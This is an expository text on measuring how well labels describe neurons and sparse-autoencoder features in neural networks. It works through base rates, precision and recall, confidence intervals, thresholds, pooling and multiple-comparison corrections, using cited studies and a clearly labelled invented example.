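A unit that fires on everything scores only 1. The team set each unit's threshold so that it fired on about 1% of random inputs, which makes the highest possible score about 100. In one test, the inputs were video patches, and the altered versions were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. When the video showed a rotation in depth, the average score in one network rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, a large relative gain. Even so, second-layer units fired on only about a fifth of the frames within a twelfth of a second of their best inputs.

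If the altered inputs are a fair sample of the concept's forms, then by Bayes' rule the ratio also equals the probability of the concept after a response divided by its probability beforehand. The unit with 95% hits scores 0.95/0.01094, or 87, so a response raises the probability of the concept from 0.1% to 8.7%. A unit can therefore have a high invariance score even if most of its responses are to inputs without the concept. The test also starts from whatever activates the unit most, so it cannot show whether a label describes those inputs correctly.

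### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports several measures for the same units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, calculated from about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

Unit 1199 in layer fc6 is an excellent detector of monarch butterflies by two measures. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed a monarch, a precision of 98%. An earlier study had required only 75% to call a unit an object detector. The unit also scored 0.92 out of 1 on the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used.

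However, the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so at the threshold that admits the top 60 photographs, the hit rate is 5%. A lower threshold admits more monarchs, but also far more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-positive rate. The gap there was 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the photographs above this threshold did not show monarchs, although their other figures imply at most 98.7%. This is an example of the base-rate problem in a real network, because monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the collection.

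The selectivity index is high for a similar reason. A score of 0.92 means that photographs of monarchs activate the unit, on average, 24 times as strongly as other photographs do. Tens of thousands of the other photographs exceed the threshold, but most do not activate the unit at all, which keeps their average low. In a later layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on this index, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their top 60 photographs.

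How selective a unit must be to be called a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. Gale and colleagues consider it reasonable to use the term if, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false positives. Its recall and precision then both exceed 50% at that threshold.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A useful score should fall when someone replaces a correct label with a worse one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked whether 18 measures do this. They started with a concept that fitted a unit well and altered the list of inputs that contain it. In one test they deleted a random half of the entries to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other they doubled the list by adding random inputs, to imitate a label that is too broad. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of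 units in both tests.

A hypothetical unit shows why many measures fail. It fires with strength 1 on all 1,000 cats in a collection of a million photographs and on nothing else. Half of the cats are black, and the collection also contains 1,000 dogs.

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | ROC area | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "black cat" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
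| "cat or dog" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With the label "black cat", the unit has only 500 false positives among the 999,500 photographs without a black cat, so recall, ROC area and the difference of means hardly change. Precision does not change when the label widens to "cat or dog". F1 is the only measure in the table that falls clearly with both labels.

The results for real units were similar. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of the entries, the ROC area fell noticeably for only 53% of units, recall for 46% and the difference of means for 60%. Doubling the list never lowered precision. F1, the Jaccard index, the correlation between activation and label, and two other measures passed both tests. But correlation failed when half of the sample consisted of the inputs that activate the unit most. Researchers often sample this way to save effort.

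Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how much this shortcut can conceal. They tested the labels GPT-4 had written for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from about 1,700 whose labels had scored best in the original evaluation. The neuron's activity and GPT-4's predictions of it had a correlation of at least 0.8 for every neuron in that pool. For each label, a language model wrote sentences containing words that fitted it. The team also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the passages fitted the label.

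On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test inputs that fitted its label, and 50% of the inputs that activated it fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". (The paper calls the 64% precision and the 50% recall, the reverse of the usage above, because it treats the label as a prediction about the neuron. Oikarinen's paper does the same.) The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The original score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1). Swapping a neuron's value between prompts also produced no evidence that the model used the neurons for the labelled concepts.

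The original evaluation had used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" but not "2001", and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts will include it in only about one in 200 evaluations, so the incorrect label will nearly always receive a perfect score.

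### One invented feature in five forms

The numbers in this example are invented. A language model that also accepts images has an SAE feature labelled "earthquakes". A researcher collects 60 items about earthquakes in each of five forms, and judges who cannot see the activations confirm that every item is about an earthquake. The researcher also collects 60 English texts that use earthquake vocabulary but are not about earthquakes, such as "The resignation shook the party, and the aftershocks lasted all summer", and 600 unrelated English texts. The feature counts as responding to an item if it is active at any position in it.

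| Items | Responses | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57 of 60 | 95% | 86–98% |
| English paraphrase | 54 of 60 | 90% | 80–95% |
| Russian | 51 of 60 | 85% | 74–92% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 33 of 60 | 55% | 42–67% |
| Images | 12 of 60 | 20% | 12–32% |
| Earthquake words, no earthquake | 24 of 60 | 40% | 29–53% |
| Unrelated texts | 6 of 600 | 1% | 0.5–2.2% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured share, $n$ the number of items and $z = 1.96$, the limits are

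$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The simpler textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, runs from 89% to an impossible 101% for the English items. It is also too narrow on average in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that with 100 items, intervals of this kind contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and recommends Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval.

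The average hit rate over the five forms is 207 out of 300, or 69%, with an interval of 64–74%. None of the five forms has a hit rate in that range, although the average looks like a fairly precise estimate of a fairly good feature. The average also depends on which forms the researcher included, even though the feature stays the same. It would be 81% without the images, or 75% if the researcher kept the images and added two sets of English paraphrases, each with a hit rate of 90%.

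A claim about all five forms depends on the one with the lowest rate, which is images at 20%. The lowest of several estimates is often low partly by chance, so it needs a wider interval. Giving each form a 99% interval keeps the chance that any of the five intervals misses its true rate to about 5%, and the upper limit for images is then 36%. The rate for images is therefore too low to be explained by chance alone. The gap between English and Serbian is also too large to be chance. The gap between the English originals and the paraphrases could be chance, but showing that the two rates are practically the same would require an equivalence test.

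When the feature is scored as on or off, the ROC area is 0.97 against unrelated texts but 0.78 against texts that share the vocabulary. The feature evidently responds more to earthquakes than to the words alone, since it activates on 95% of the earthquake texts and 40% of the texts that only share their vocabulary. But the words alone activate it far more often than unrelated text does.

For someone who wants to find texts about earthquakes, the unrelated texts may matter more. Suppose that out of 100,000 English texts, 100 are about earthquakes and another 100 use earthquake words figuratively. The feature would fire on 95 of the earthquake texts, 40 of the figurative ones and 998 of the 99,800 unrelated ones. Only about 8% of the texts it fired on would be about earthquakes.

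All of these controls are in English, so the false-positive rate is unknown for images and for Russian and Serbian text. If the feature also fires on 20% of images without an earthquake, its 12 hits among the images are not evidence that it represents the concept. The Russian and Serbian hits could be uninformative for the same reason. The data support a label such as "English text about earthquakes, and often figurative uses of earthquake words". A note should add that the feature also fires on most Russian texts about earthquakes, but misses nearly half of those in Serbian Cyrillic and most earthquake images. This is clumsier than "earthquakes", but users can see from it that the feature is unsuitable for searching a photo archive.

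### Threshold and pooling

Suppose the researcher now counts a response only if the activation is well above zero. Hits fall to 45 in English and 9 in Serbian, responses to figurative uses fall to 6, and responses to unrelated texts fall to zero. The feature now scores as much more selective and much less invariant, although only the definition of a response has changed. Goodfellow's team avoided choosing a threshold freely by fixing how often each unit fires on random inputs. Researchers should settle on a rule before they look at the test items.

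Even zero responses to 600 unrelated texts would not show that most of a unit's responses are correct if the concept is rare. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.5% by the 3/n bound. With a hit rate of 75% and a concept that occurs in 0.1% of texts, that rate would produce about 500 false positives for every 75 hits, a precision of 13%. To show that at least half of the responses are correct, the researcher would need about 4,000 unrelated texts with no responses.

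A feature has a separate activation for every token, so researchers also have to reduce these to one value. Ma and colleagues took the highest activation in each text, as Huang's team did for phrases of several tokens. This catches a brief response but gives longer texts more chances to trigger a false positive. Suppose each token is equally likely to activate a feature, independently of the others. If 1% of unrelated 100-token texts activate it, about 10% of unrelated 1,000-token texts will. Control texts must therefore be about as long as the texts that contain the concept, as Karne's unrelated sentences were. An image may also occupy many more positions than a sentence, so comparing the two is unfair unless the control images are as large as the images that show the concept.

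Averaging over all tokens has the opposite weakness, since a strong response to one word almost vanishes in a long text. Using only the last token, as Karne did, at least removes the effect of length. When Karne tried averaging as well, the comparisons between scripts, wordings and languages came out in the same order, but the results differed less clearly from those for unrelated sentences.

### Finding a feature and testing it

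The invented test is fair only if the researcher did not choose the feature for its score on the same items. Suppose 1,000 features each have a true hit rate of 85%. On 60 items, the luckiest feature will almost certainly score at least 58, or 97%. On 60 new items, that feature's expected score is 51. Oikarinen's team therefore advises researchers to evaluate a label on data that were not used to write it. For SAE features, this also means keeping the test items away from the language model that writes the label.

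A large search can also turn up features that have nothing to do with the concept. If a feature fires at random on 1% of texts, the probability that it fires on five or more of 60 earthquake texts is about 1 in 2,900. Five firings would therefore be good evidence if the feature had been chosen in advance, but in an SAE with 16,384 such features, about six would fire that often by chance.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a search can push a score from its true value. They consider the reverse case, in which someone tries many labels on one unit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a hit rate measured on $n$ items with the concept is off by no more than

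$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 60 items and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin is about 18 percentage points, which is more cautious than Wilson's. If the researcher searches 1,000 labels, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/1000$ makes the margin valid for all of them at once but widens it to 30 points. Only items with the concept count towards the sample size, so random sampling is a slow way to measure the hit rate for a rare concept. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, finding 60 examples takes about 60,000 inputs. Yan and colleagues also suggest repeating the search on 100 resampled versions of the data and reporting enough of the most frequent winning labels to cover 95 of the results, instead of a single best label.

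*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that an uncorrected search can find correlations with a concept even in an untrained model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The AI version used 300 sentences from film reviews and a copy of BERT with random weights. Some components of the model's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of comparisons filters out correlations this weak, but an effect can be clearly larger than chance and still no larger than in an untrained network, so the paper also recommends running the same analysis on a randomised model.

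The strictest common correction divides the significance level by the number of features searched. A more lenient one limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features kept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the lenient correction to the 512 most active features of an SAE for a small language model, again using positive and negative film reviews. Each feature was compared with an artificial copy that had the same correlations with the other features but no information about sentiment. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10%, 129 features remained. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three-quarters are noise or spurious, but a feature can also fail because its signal is too weak to detect in the sample or because another feature carries the same information.

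Surviving such a correction shows only that a feature is associated with the concept. A feature that fires on 10% of earthquake texts and 1% of others could pass easily with enough data, yet it would miss 90% of earthquake texts. A high score on any of these measures also doesn't establish what would happen if someone changed the feature's activity. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation data alone generally cannot determine this.
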